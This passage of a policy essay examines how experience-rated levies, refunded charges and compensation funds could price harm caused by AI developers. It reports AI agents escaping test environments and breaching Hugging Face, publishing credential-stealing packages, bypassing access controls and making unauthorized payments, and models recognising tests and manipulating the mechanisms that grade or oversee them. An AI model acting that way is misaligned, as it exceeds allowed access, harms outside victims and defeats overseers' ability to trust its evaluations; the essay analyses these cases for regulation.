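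Injured Workers Online, an advocacy site in Ontario, argues that there is little or no evidence that experience rating makes workplaces safer, and that it encourages employers to outsource dangerous jobs to temporary employment agencies. The first claim is too strong given the results on deaths and serious injuries, but outsourcing is a plausible way for a company to keep accidents off its record. An AI developer could try something similar by licensing its model to a separate company that runs the riskiest services.

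Like NCCI, California tries to keep employers from hiding small claims. It ignores the first $250 of every claim, which removes any incentive not to report first-aid cases, according to WCIRB's *The first $250 of every claim is excluded*. Employers can still gain by hiding larger claims, but injured workers have a reason to report those because they receive money. If an AI levy paid victims nothing, people harmed by a developer's model would have less reason to report the harm.

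### Disability and unemployment insurance

Some countries also charge employers according to how many of their workers end up on disability benefits. The Netherlands began doing this in 1998. According to Lengagne's review, Koning used data for 2000 to 2002 to compare firms whose premiums changed by different amounts, and found that experience rating substantially reduced the number of people entering disability insurance. The number of new Dutch claimants kept falling until 2007, and experience rating may explain part of the decline.

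In Finland, experience rating rises steadily with employer size, from none for the smallest employers to full rating for the largest. In an earlier study, Kyyrä found no significant effect on the number of older employees who went on disability benefits, even though a new claim could be very expensive for the employer. Employers may have found the calculations too complex or may not have known about them. *The Effects of Employers' Disability and Unemployment Insurance Costs on Benefit Inflows* (Kyyrä and Tuomala, 2022) examines a reform that made large firms share these costs for a new group of blue-collar workers. This time, fewer people went on sickness and disability benefits, and more took part in vocational rehabilitation.

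The different results may reflect different workers or better-informed employers. Awareness should be less of a problem among leading AI developers, which can easily afford an analyst to work out what an extra incident would cost, but it could matter for small companies that build products on their models. The increase in rehabilitation, like the quicker returns to work in Ontario, suggests that a charge based on the cost of harm can also change what firms do after something goes wrong. For an AI developer, this might mean detecting a break-in early and helping the victim contain it.

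US states base each employer's unemployment insurance tax partly on the benefits paid to its former workers. Some employers escaped a bad record by setting up a new company, waiting until it earned a low rate, and then moving a large workforce into it. In 2004, Congress required states to close this loophole by transferring an employer's record along with its workers when the two companies have common owners. States also cap the tax rate, much as workers' compensation plans cap surcharges. Without experience rating, employers that rarely lay people off subsidize those that often do. In Finland, where the ordinary unemployment tax is not experience-rated, Korpela (2025), in *Experience rating the unemployment insurance tax*, calculates that about half of all unemployment costs come from employers that pay less than 10% of the tax.

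### Sweden's refunded charge on nitrogen oxides

Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and acid rain, bases each plant's payment on current emissions rather than past claims. It began in 1992 at 40 kronor per kilogram and rose to 50 in 2008. It first applied to boilers and other combustion units that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year, and the threshold had fallen to 25 by 1997. Smaller units were exempt because continuous measurement would have been too expensive for them. Without a refund, this exemption would have given small plants an advantage over large ones. Sweden avoids this by returning nearly all the money to the plants that pay, in proportion to the energy they produce.

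Let *e* be a plant's emissions and *q* its energy output, and let *E* and *Q* be the totals for all the plants in the scheme. With a charge of *t* per kilogram, and ignoring administrative costs, the plant's net payment is

$$t\left(e - \frac{q}{Q}E\right) = tq\left(\frac{e}{q} - \frac{E}{Q}\right).$$

The plant therefore makes a net payment only if it emits more per unit of energy than the average. If the average is 0.3 kilograms per megawatt-hour, a plant that produces 100,000 megawatt-hours a year and emits 0.2 kilograms per megawatt-hour pays 800,000 kronor at the original rate and gets back 1.2 million, a gain of 400,000. A plant of the same size that emits 0.4 kilograms per megawatt-hour loses 400,000.

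Average nitrogen oxide emissions fell from about 0.4 kilograms per megawatt-hour in 1992 to about 0.25 by 2000, a drop of roughly 40%. Meters helped plants achieve this drop as well as prove it, since operators can reduce emissions by adjusting the temperature and air supply during combustion, but need continuous readings to find the best settings. The charge may not have caused the whole drop. Many plants also had emission limits in their permits, and there was no group of similar large plants outside the scheme for comparison.

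The refund has a weakness that the economist Carolyn Fischer has analyzed. When a plant emits one kilogram less, it saves *t*, but the pool of money to be refunded also shrinks by *t*. If the plant produces a share *s* of the energy, its own refund falls by *st*, so its net saving is only

$$(1-s)\,t.$$

For a plant with 1% of the output, this is 39.6 kronor out of 40, so the loss hardly matters in Sweden, where the scheme covers hundreds of units. The loss can be serious in a market with a few large firms. An AI developer with 40% of the market would count only 60% of the harm it prevented, and a monopolist would count none, because it would get all its money back. A pooled levy has the opposite effect, giving the largest firm the strongest incentive.

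Fischer also shows that reductions cost more than necessary when firms differ in size. With a charge of 40, the developer with 40% of the market would reject any measure costing more than 24 per unit of harm prevented, while a small rival would pay almost 40. She compares this scheme with one in which the government fixes the refund per unit of output in advance. In a market with two unequal firms, the fixed refund achieves the same emissions per unit of output at a lower overall cost, and with lower total emissions.

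A government that wanted to return all the money could instead divide each developer's payment only among its rivals. Each developer would then save the full charge when it prevented harm, whatever its market share. But it would also receive more when its rivals did more harm, so it would have a reason to keep its safety methods to itself, as it would under relative rating.

A refund also makes the levy much less effective at limiting use. A developer with average safety would pay nothing on balance, however many tasks its models carried out. Sweden accepted this because it wanted cleaner energy rather than less energy. An AI levy with a full refund would make sense for a government that wanted safer AI but did not aim to reduce its use.

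### From frequent injuries to rare disasters

Workplace injuries and nitrogen oxide emissions are frequent enough to count. Officials can usually trace them to one employer or plant, and there are enough firms for researchers to compare. Even so, the effects of charges can be hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues studied almost 8,000 employers but could not confirm a 17% drop in claims, because 56% of the newly rated employers and 72% of the others had no claims in four years.

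The same approach would not work for catastrophes. Suppose ten AI developers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years is then about 18%. If an experience-rated levy halved the risk, the chance would be about 10%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would be the most likely outcome either way, so nobody could tell from the record whether the levy had worked.

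The most hopeful evidence is the fall in deaths in Ontario, where premiums depended largely on ordinary injuries. A guardrail prevents both broken legs and deaths, so a firm that installs one to reduce claims for broken legs will also prevent some deaths. Some AI precautions may work the same way. A system that detects small break-ins might also catch the start of a much larger attack. But a developer could eliminate every small break-in without making it any harder for someone to use its model to design a biological weapon.

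## Measuring an AI developer's safety record

The break-in example assumes that the government knows how many break-ins each developer's AI causes. Workers' compensation programs can count injuries from claims because injured workers know they are hurt and who employs them. But the victim of an AI break-in may not know that it happened or whose model did it. A rated AI levy would therefore need rules about what counts as an incident, how much weight each one gets, and which developer's record it goes on.

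### Injuries, breaches and near misses

The narrowest rule would count only injuries and very large losses. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes close to this. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that three of the law's four categories apply only after serious harm. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if someone is killed or injured. The category for catastrophes starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the developer judges that this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

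A levy based on injuries would have missed an attack in July 2026 in which nobody was hurt. During a cybersecurity test, about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped from their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, including serious harm to property, but "property" there appears to mean physical objects. The European Commission, which enforces the rule, interprets it to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but that interpretation does not bind the courts. OpenAI reported the attack.

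The Institute for Law & AI wants California to list events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, and to require developers to report them whether or not harm results. Such a list would suit a levy much better than a test of "materially increased" risk, because a firm that pays for each incident has a reason to judge doubtful cases in its own favor.

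The institute would also count near misses, such as when an agent tries to leave its test environment and the barrier holds. These are more common than breaches, so they provide more data, but they can make a careful firm look bad. Suppose two developers each have 100 escape attempts a year. One developer's barriers stop 99 and the other's stop 60. If every attempt counts equally, the two have identical records, although the first had one breach and the second had 40. A near miss should therefore count for much less than a breach.

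The government also has to decide what counts as a single incident. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade. OpenAI refers to these posts together as the "wiki incident". Counting everything with a common cause as one incident is reasonable for predicting future accidents, but a charge per incident would then give the developer no reason to stop its agents after the first post, so the charge has to grow with the damage.

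### How much should an incident count?

Dollars of damage are the natural unit for a levy meant to make firms bear the harm they cause, but many incidents have no obvious dollar value. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one OpenAI model that bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, and another that made an unauthorized payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. OpenAI marked the first case "critical" but not the second, while a scale based on financial losses might well rank the second higher.

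The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and how deceptive it was. These ratings may predict serious trouble better than victims' losses do, since an agent that lies to get a harmless file might lie to get a dangerous one. But they do not measure those losses. A levy could be based on actual losses where they exist and otherwise on a fixed tariff, such as an amount for each outside system an agent enters or each person whose data it takes. A tariff is crude, but a developer would know in advance how much it would save by preventing a breach.

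### Incidents per what?

Businesses' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for AI insurance by insurers and AI researchers. If incidents had only doubled that year, AI would have become safer per dollar spent on it. A rating formula accounts for growth by comparing the harm a firm causes, *A*, with the harm expected from an average firm of its size, *E*. To calculate *E*, the government needs a measure of firm size.

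Tokens are easy to count, but counting them can reward developers for making their models long-winded. Suppose a levy's base depends on revenue while *E* depends on tokens. The developer in the break-in example has a base of $50 million and average harm. If it makes its models produce twice as many tokens per task at the same price, *E* doubles, and with a credibility weight of 0.3 its levy falls to $42.5 million, even though it has prevented no break-ins. If the base also depends on tokens, the base doubles too and the levy rises to $85 million, so the developer can't lower its levy this way. The base and the expected harm should therefore always use the same measure.

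Counting users would give the same weight to someone who asks for recipes and a company that runs thousands of agents. Tasks correspond most closely to opportunities for harm, but they range from a one-line translation to a day of unsupervised work on a company's servers. Workers' compensation handles the same problem with roofers and office clerks by setting a separate average rate for each line of work. An AI levy would need classes of tasks, and rules to stop developers from putting risky tasks in low-rate classes.

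The choice of denominator can change a rate greatly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the company's models might have reached the internet, and a later search of many other kinds of transcripts. The table compares these searches with a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

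| Source of the count | Incidents | Out of | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first search | 3 | 141,000 transcripts | 21 |
| Anthropic, wider search | 4 | 481 million transcripts | 0.008 |
| UK institute's test of one model | 9 | 43 runs | 209,000 |

The incident rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 between Anthropic's two searches, mostly because the second included transcripts in which little could go wrong. All these incidents happened in testing, which generates no sales. A levy that measured a company's size by its sales would have no denominator for them, so it would also have to count the tokens the company uses internally.

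### Harm that appears late

Most of the incidents OpenAI has disclosed happened in May or June 2026, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. Anthropic learned in August of a break-in from January. Other harm could take years to appear, for example if an agent leaves a weakness in software and a criminal eventually finds it.

If incidents counted in the year they were discovered, a developer could postpone its bill by searching for them slowly. It would be better to count each incident in the year it happened and recalculate that year's bill, as retrospective rating does. Washington State's final recalculation comes 33 months after the year ends, which would be late enough to include the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic found, though perhaps not the hidden weakness.

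Waiting for more data makes a developer's safety record more complete but less relevant to its current systems. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, that length would grow roughly 500-fold over the three-year window that most rating plans use. They expect models based on past losses to always lag behind the technology.

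### Whose record does it go on?

Anthropic's four break-ins happened in tests that an outside partner had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, but later walked the letter back.

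When the parties have a contract, the simplest solution is to put the whole incident on the developer's record and let them divide the cost by contract. A developer that pays for its partners' mistakes will choose partners carefully or make them reimburse it. The same applies to deployers, the companies that build services on a model. If a deployer wants to give an agent its payroll system password, the developer can charge more or insist on safeguards. A levy that let developers pass on the blame would encourage them to move risky work to contractors, as some employers are accused of doing with dangerous jobs.

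This rule does not suit the UK test, because the institute deliberately turned on internet access and the model ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's general releases. Official tests should probably be exempt, since fewer developers would submit their models to government testers if incidents of this kind raised their levy.

A criminal user has no contract that would make him pay for the harm he causes. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse. Suppose a hacker uses one company's model to find a flaw and another's to write the attack, which does $1 million of damage. If a refusal by either model would have stopped him, each developer could have prevented all of the damage. Counting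 only half of it against each developer would halve their incentive to prevent the attack.

The government could instead enter $1 million on each record. If a tenth of the industry's harm involves two models, the records would add up to 110% of the actual harm. Scaling all charges down to match would reduce the incentive by about 9 cents on each dollar, which seems small. Missing evidence is a bigger problem, because investigators may find traces of only one model, probably the one whose developer keeps better logs. All developers would need to keep similar logs for the rule to be fair.

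A developer's safety record is even harder to measure when its models are open-weight. Suppose a developer publishes a model, someone removes its safeguards, and someone else uses it for break-ins. The developer cannot monitor the altered model, withdraw it, or tell from the number of downloads how many tasks it carries out. If the break-ins never count against the developer, companies could keep harm off their records by publishing their models. If they all count indefinitely, few companies would publish models. A compromise would be to count only harm that criminals could not have done with models already available, but somebody would have to judge what they could have done. The developer also cannot fix a problem by the time it appears in the record. A charge at release would work better, although it would have to be based on predicted risk.

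### When a record is mostly luck

Suppose investigators solve all these problems, and the only incidents left to count are serious ones. One developer causes 0.5 a year on average and an equally large rival causes 1. If incidents occur independently, the safer developer records at least as many as its rival in about 53% of years. The two tie in 35% of years, usually with no incidents, and the safer one records more in 18%. If the averages are 5 and 10, the safer developer records at least as many in only 12% of years. It would take ten years of records at the lower rates to tell the developers apart as reliably as one year at the higher rates, and by then both would have replaced their models many times.

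Real records would probably be even less reliable, because incidents cluster. A single flaw can affect hundreds of agents at once, as it did in the Hugging Face attack.

A standard actuarial formula shows what this means for the credibility weight:

$$Z = \frac{n}{n+k}.$$

Here *n* is the number of years on record, and *k* is the variance in a firm's yearly count due to luck, divided by the variance between firms' true rates. If half the firms average 0.5 incidents a year and half average 1, the variance from luck is 0.75 and the variance between firms is 0.0625, so *k* is 12 and three years of records should get a weight of 0.2. If the averages are 5 and 10 instead, *k* is 1.2 and the same three years should get a weight of 0.71.

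A weight of 0.2 gives developers little incentive to prevent incidents. If each serious incident does $50 million of harm, a developer that halves its rate from 1 a year to 0.5 prevents $25 million of expected harm but saves only $5 million in levy. The government could raise the weight for large developers, which can survive bad luck. But a developer that averages 0.5 incidents a year still has at least one in 39% of years. Customers would often avoid the safer firm if they judged safety by developers' ratings, as some construction clients do with builders' ratings.

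Breaches and near misses may happen often enough to measure, but a firm with few of them could still be at risk of causing a disaster.

### The records of late 2026

Existing reports would not be enough to calculate a levy. SB 53 requires a developer to report only when the incident happened, why the law covers it, whether the company was using the model internally, and a brief description. The public sees only an annual summary. The law covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the Institute for Law & AI cannot tell from public data whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI, but warns that lawmakers must be ready to revise or replace such thresholds as the technology changes. A levy with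 a size threshold would also give developers an incentive to do risky work with models just below it.

The EU's rule has a different gap, since it is unclear how far the rule covers models that a company uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack mainly involved a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident, and it has not said whether it told the EU about a June breach of an Australian health portal.

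The most detailed public record is the one OpenAI publishes voluntarily, which listed 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents by mid-October 2026. The four newest cases all happened in June, but OpenAI found out about three of them only in August or September. The list certainly doesn't cover everyone affected. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company has notified more than 100 organizations and expects its review of about 50 petabytes of data to take months. A competitor with no published cases might be safer, or it might not have looked for any.

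CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the White House accord behind these commitments as nonbinding. The announced commitments do not include a common definition of an incident, which would be needed to compare the six companies under a levy.

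### How much can an outsider verify?

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, the company's monitoring looked weaker than outsiders would have thought.

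A levy discount is supposed to reward precautions, so the reason the risk was low matters as much as the conclusion that it was low. The reviewers could not vouch for Anthropic's precautions. A discount based on the same evidence would have rewarded Anthropic for the limits of its models, which are likely to disappear as the models improve.

The reviewers had relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access to company data for a November review of a different section, on the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Better access evidently lets outsiders disagree with a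 company on specific points.

An auditor also has to be independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first "embedded evaluator" is the consulting firm Accenture, which has access much like an employee's. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. If an auditor's findings determined a developer's tax bill, the tax authority should choose the auditor, pay it out of the levy, and use the same one for rival developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that sharing an auditor is feasible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in one pilot assessment.

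### Paying for honesty

A levy on reported incidents is partly a tax on finding and reporting them. Suppose one developer causes 50 incidents a year and detects 90% of them, while a rival of the same size causes 100 and detects 20%. If both report honestly, the safer developer reports 45 incidents and its rival reports 20, so the safer developer pays more because it monitors its models better.

Heavier charges for concealment can discourage developers from hiding incidents they know about. Outsiders do sometimes expose hidden incidents. The researchers who described the wiki incident rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. If there is a one-in-five chance that outsiders will expose an incident, the charge for hiding it must be at least five times the charge for reporting it. If the charge for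 reporting were $50 million, the charge for hiding would have to be at least $250 million, which a startup could not pay. Audits that raised the chance of exposure to one in two would reduce the necessary charge to $100 million.

Discounts for self-reporting can weaken the incentive to invest in safety. If reporting an incident halved its effect on the levy, the monitoring system in the break-in example would save the developer $4.5 million in levy instead of $9 million. Adding the $3 million saved through fewer lawsuits and lost customers would bring the total to $7.5 million, too little to justify spending $10 million on the system. A reported incident should therefore carry the full charge, and a hidden incident should carry a higher one. In aviation, people who report incidents are protected from sanctions, and Trout and colleagues want a similar voluntary, anonymous database for AI.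 This seems right for near misses, which firms can easily hide and engineers can learn a lot from, but an anonymous report cannot affect any firm's rating.

Penalties and discounts don't help with incidents that a developer has never looked for. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. Under a rated levy, that discovery would have raised the amount it owed. The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to discourage willful blindness. Random audits are unlikely to catch serious incidents. An auditor who drew a million transcripts at random from Anthropic's 481 million would have less than a 1% chance of finding any of the four break-ins, so audits have to concentrate on the riskiest work.

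Auditors could also stage harmless incidents and see how many a developer notices. In the example, they would find that one developer catches 90% and the other 20%. Dividing each developer's incident count by its detection rate gives the true figures, 50 and 100. With this correction, better monitoring would no longer raise a developer's levy. The correction works only if staged incidents are about as hard to detect as real ones. It is also unreliable when a developer catches very few incidents, because a few lucky detections would have a large effect on the estimate.

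Incidents that leave evidence outside the company, such as a break-in at another organization, are the safest basis for a levy because the victim can confirm them. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organizations suggest there may be enough such incidents to count, at least at the largest developers.

### Test scores as a substitute

A government could test the models itself instead of waiting for incidents. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use test scores as a proxy for loss data when setting prices. Testing largely solves the problem of small samples. If one model misbehaves in 5% of test runs and another in 10%, a thousand runs of each will almost always identify the safer one.

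The developer, however, can tune its model to the test. Suppose a good score cuts its levy by $9 million. Making the model safer costs $10 million, while training it to recognize and pass the test costs $1 million. The developer will train it to pass the test. This may happen even if the developer doesn't intend it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The company also disclosed in a filing with US regulators, described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, that AI systems, including its own, have tried to manipulate the mechanisms that grade or oversee them.

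Some scores reward the wrong behavior even when no one cheats. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarizes Anthropic's advice on designing safety tests. A model that refuses every question about suicide does well on a test of refusals but fails a person in crisis. A model may also handle a harmful first message correctly but give in by the fifth. Results can depend on details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice. Anthropic recommends testing long conversations and measuring both how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it helps with harmful ones.

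Secret tests that change often and look like ordinary work would be harder to prepare for. The government could also check each year whether developers with better scores had fewer breaches, and give less weight to any test that failed to predict them. With only a few large developers to compare, this check would take years even for common breaches, and there might be no data on the most serious incidents.

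## Levies that pay for compensation

A government can use a levy to compensate people harmed by AI even if nobody can measure each developer's safety. The levy goes into a compensation fund, which pays the victims. Suppose developers pay the fund 50 cents for every task their AI carries out, and the fund pays $500,000 to the victim of each break-in. The developer in the break-in example then contributes $50 million a year, which covers the payments to its 100 victims. If it buys the $10 million monitoring system, the fund pays only 40 victims and keeps $30 million, but the developer still owes $50 million. The levy fully compensates every victim but gives the developer no reason to prevent break-ins.

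Paying victims and deterring harm are therefore separate aims. Whether a fund does both depends on how it sets contributions, whether it replaces lawsuits, and whether it can recover money from the firm at fault.

A fund that replaces lawsuits can reduce firms' incentive to invest in safety. Without the fund, the monitoring system saved the developer $3 million a year through fewer lawsuits and fewer lost customers. If victims can no longer sue, only the savings from keeping customers remain. Victims can instead keep the right to sue, with the fund paying only when the firm at fault is unknown or has run out of money.

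The fund could also pay victims at once and then bill the firm at fault. If it traced half of the break-ins to the developer and recovered what it had paid the victims of those break-ins, the monitoring system would save the developer $15 million a year and be worth buying, even with a flat contribution.

Victims' claims could also supply some of the incident data that a government would need to rate developers by their records.

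### Four American trust funds

The United States has used taxes on vaccines, oil, chemicals and coal to pay for harm linked to those products. The table gives the 1992 rates for chemicals and coal from Fullerton (1996), in *Why Have Separate Environmental Taxes?*

| Fund | Rate and base | What the fund pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine injuries | 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents | Injuries from covered vaccines, without proof of fault |
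| Oil spills | 9 cents a barrel of crude oil or imported petroleum products, until the end of 2025 | Emergency response and damage claims, with the right to bill the spiller |
| Superfund (toxic sites) | 18 cents a barrel of petroleum in 2026; 22 cents to $4.87 a ton on 42 chemicals in 1992 | Cleanup when the polluter is unknown or cannot do the work |
| Black lung disease | $1.10 a ton of coal from underground mines and 55 cents from surface mines, up to 4.4% of its value | Benefits for disabled miners when no responsible employer pays |

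People injured by a covered vaccine must apply to the federal program before they can sue the manufacturer. Under the program, they do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The tax that funds it is the same for every manufacturer of a given type of vaccine, so a company that makes its version safer does not pay less. Regulators who approve and inspect vaccines have to supply the incentive to improve safety.

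The coal tax tracks risk slightly more closely, because the rate is higher for underground mines, where miners generally breathe more dust. But an owner who controls dust well still pays the same rate as one who neglects it in the same type of mine. Owners have a separate reason to control dust, because employers are supposed to pay benefits to their own disabled miners, and the fund pays when they don't.

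The oil spill fund shows how a flat tax can work alongside strong liability. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) explains that the government can use the fund immediately and then recover the costs from the companies responsible. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, BP and other companies paid about $67 billion directly. The fund can now spend at most $1.5 billion on any one spill, about 2% of that sum. The prospect of paying for a spill therefore gives a tanker owner a good reason to avoid one, and the nine-cent tax adds nothing to that incentive.

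A company can often cap that liability, and if it spends more than the cap, it can ask the fund to reimburse the difference. For damage above the cap, the fund protects the company as well as the victims.

The oil tax also had a gap. In 2011 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) concluded that crude oil from oil sands was exempt, even though the fund still pays when that oil spills. A fund financed by a levy on token sales would have a similar problem with open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own computers buy no tokens from its developer.

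By late 2024 the oil spill fund held $9.6 billion and had recently earned more in interest than it spent. The tax that financed it lapsed at the end of 2025, as the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) confirmed, while the Superfund tax on petroleum continued. Ending the tax made sense if its only purpose was to fill the fund, but a corrective tax would have to continue for as long as shipping oil puts other people at risk.

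### Taxes built to raise revenue

Fullerton found that Congress designed America's environmental trust-fund taxes to raise money, with little concern for how firms behaved afterwards. Congress decided how much each fund needed and set a rate to raise that amount. For Superfund, a survey attributed 15% of the material at hazardous waste sites to petroleum, 65% to petrochemicals and 20% to inorganic substances, and Congress divided the revenue target among them in the same proportions.

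That was an attempt to make the responsible industries pay, but it missed many of the managers and shareholders who had profited from dumping waste, because they had since left. It also did not reward better conduct. The oil spill tax didn't either, since it charged the same rate whether oil was carried by pipeline, in a single-hulled tanker, or in a double-hulled tanker, which is harder to rupture.

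Fullerton doubts that such taxes place the burden on the intended industries. Oil, coal and chemicals go into almost everything, so the taxes raised costs in all 41 sectors of his model, mostly by less than 1%. One Superfund tax, a 0.12% charge on corporate income, raised about half a billion dollars a year, and Fullerton estimates that companies spent about as much complying with it. He advises a government that only wants to fund cleanups to use an existing broad tax.

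The same advice applies to a government that only wants to compensate the victims of AI. A separate levy on AI makes more sense if it also raises the price of AI enough to discourage uses that are not worth their risk. The taxes Fullerton studied were mostly too low to have this effect.

The exception was a tax on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, whose revenue did not go into a cleanup fund. In 1995 the rate was $5.35 a pound multiplied by a factor for how much the chemical damages ozone. The tax was about 54 cents a pound on a solvent with a factor of 0.1 and $53.50 a pound on a fire-extinguisher gas with a factor of 10. Producers cut their output below the limit set by an international agreement. Congress had meant the tax to capture windfall profits, so its effect on producers' conduct was unintended.

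An AI levy could likewise charge more for more dangerous classes of model, which would encourage customers to choose safer ones. It would do less to make the models within each class safer. The ozone tax applied to the production and use of the chemicals, but the damage happens when they escape, so preventing leaks didn't lower anyone's tax bill.

### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

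Nuclear power provides a model for compensating victims of accidents that could bankrupt the company responsible. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the industry must pay and guarantees that money will be available up to that limit. The plant's operator takes on all liability to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the operator also gives up most of its legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

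The money comes in layers, which Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes.

| Layer | Amount | Who pays | What determines each operator's charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $500 million per site | Private insurers, from annual premiums | Mainly the reactor's size and location, with an adjustment for its record |
| Second | About $15.8 billion | Operators of all 95 covered reactors, after an accident | An equal amount per reactor, up to about $166 million |
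| Beyond the limit | No fixed amount | Congress decides | Nothing in advance |

Only the first layer's premium depends partly on the operator's record. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) lists what the insurers consider, including radiation releases, trouble with regulators and abnormal events. The insurers compare each reactor with all the others they insure and adjust its premium, but size and location usually matter most. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A 20% discount for a good record would save the operator about $220,000 a year, which is very little for a business that runs a nuclear reactor.

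The insurers also put about three quarters of each premium into a reserve. After ten years they refund whatever the industry's claims have not used up. In 2018 they returned 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. Since the refund depends on claims across the whole industry, the reserve works like a pooled levy, and an operator that avoids an accident shares the resulting refund with the other operators.

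What operators pay for the second layer depends even less on how careful they are. They pay little in advance beyond a flat charge, which was $30,000 per reactor in 2019. If an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public, the first layer covers $500 million, and operators owe an equal share of the rest for each of the 95 reactors, or $100 million per reactor. The operator that caused the accident pays no more per reactor than any other operator.

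If that operator had halved the yearly chance of the accident, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, it would have prevented an average of $500,000 of harm a year but saved only $5,000 a year in expected payments to the second layer. A company with 20 reactors would have saved 20 times as much from the same reduction in risk, because it would have owed 20 times as much after an accident. Large firms take more care under a levy divided by market share for the same reason.

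Nuclear operators have other reasons to avoid accidents. A meltdown destroys an expensive reactor, and government inspectors can shut down a dangerous plant before an accident happens. AI developers may lose less when their product causes harm, because a model still works after a criminal uses it to attack a hospital.

The scheme has a good record of paying victims of modest accidents. During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later covered lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. The total cost, including litigation, was about $71 million, which was well within the first layer, and no American accident has reached the second layer.

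A much larger disaster could exhaust both layers. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call this limit a subsidy, since the industry does not pay for insurance against the worst outcomes. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

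Victims might have to wait even for compensation within the limit, because each reactor owes at most $24.7 million a year for any one accident, to protect operators' finances. The $100 million in the example would therefore take just over four years to collect. Operators must also prove every year that they could pay, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or enough cash. If an operator defaults, eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* allows the government to pay on its behalf, claim its property, and suspend or end its license. An AI fund that relied on payments after a disaster would need similar guarantees, because a disaster might scare customers and investors away from every developer at once.

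### Fees that depend on the size of the plant

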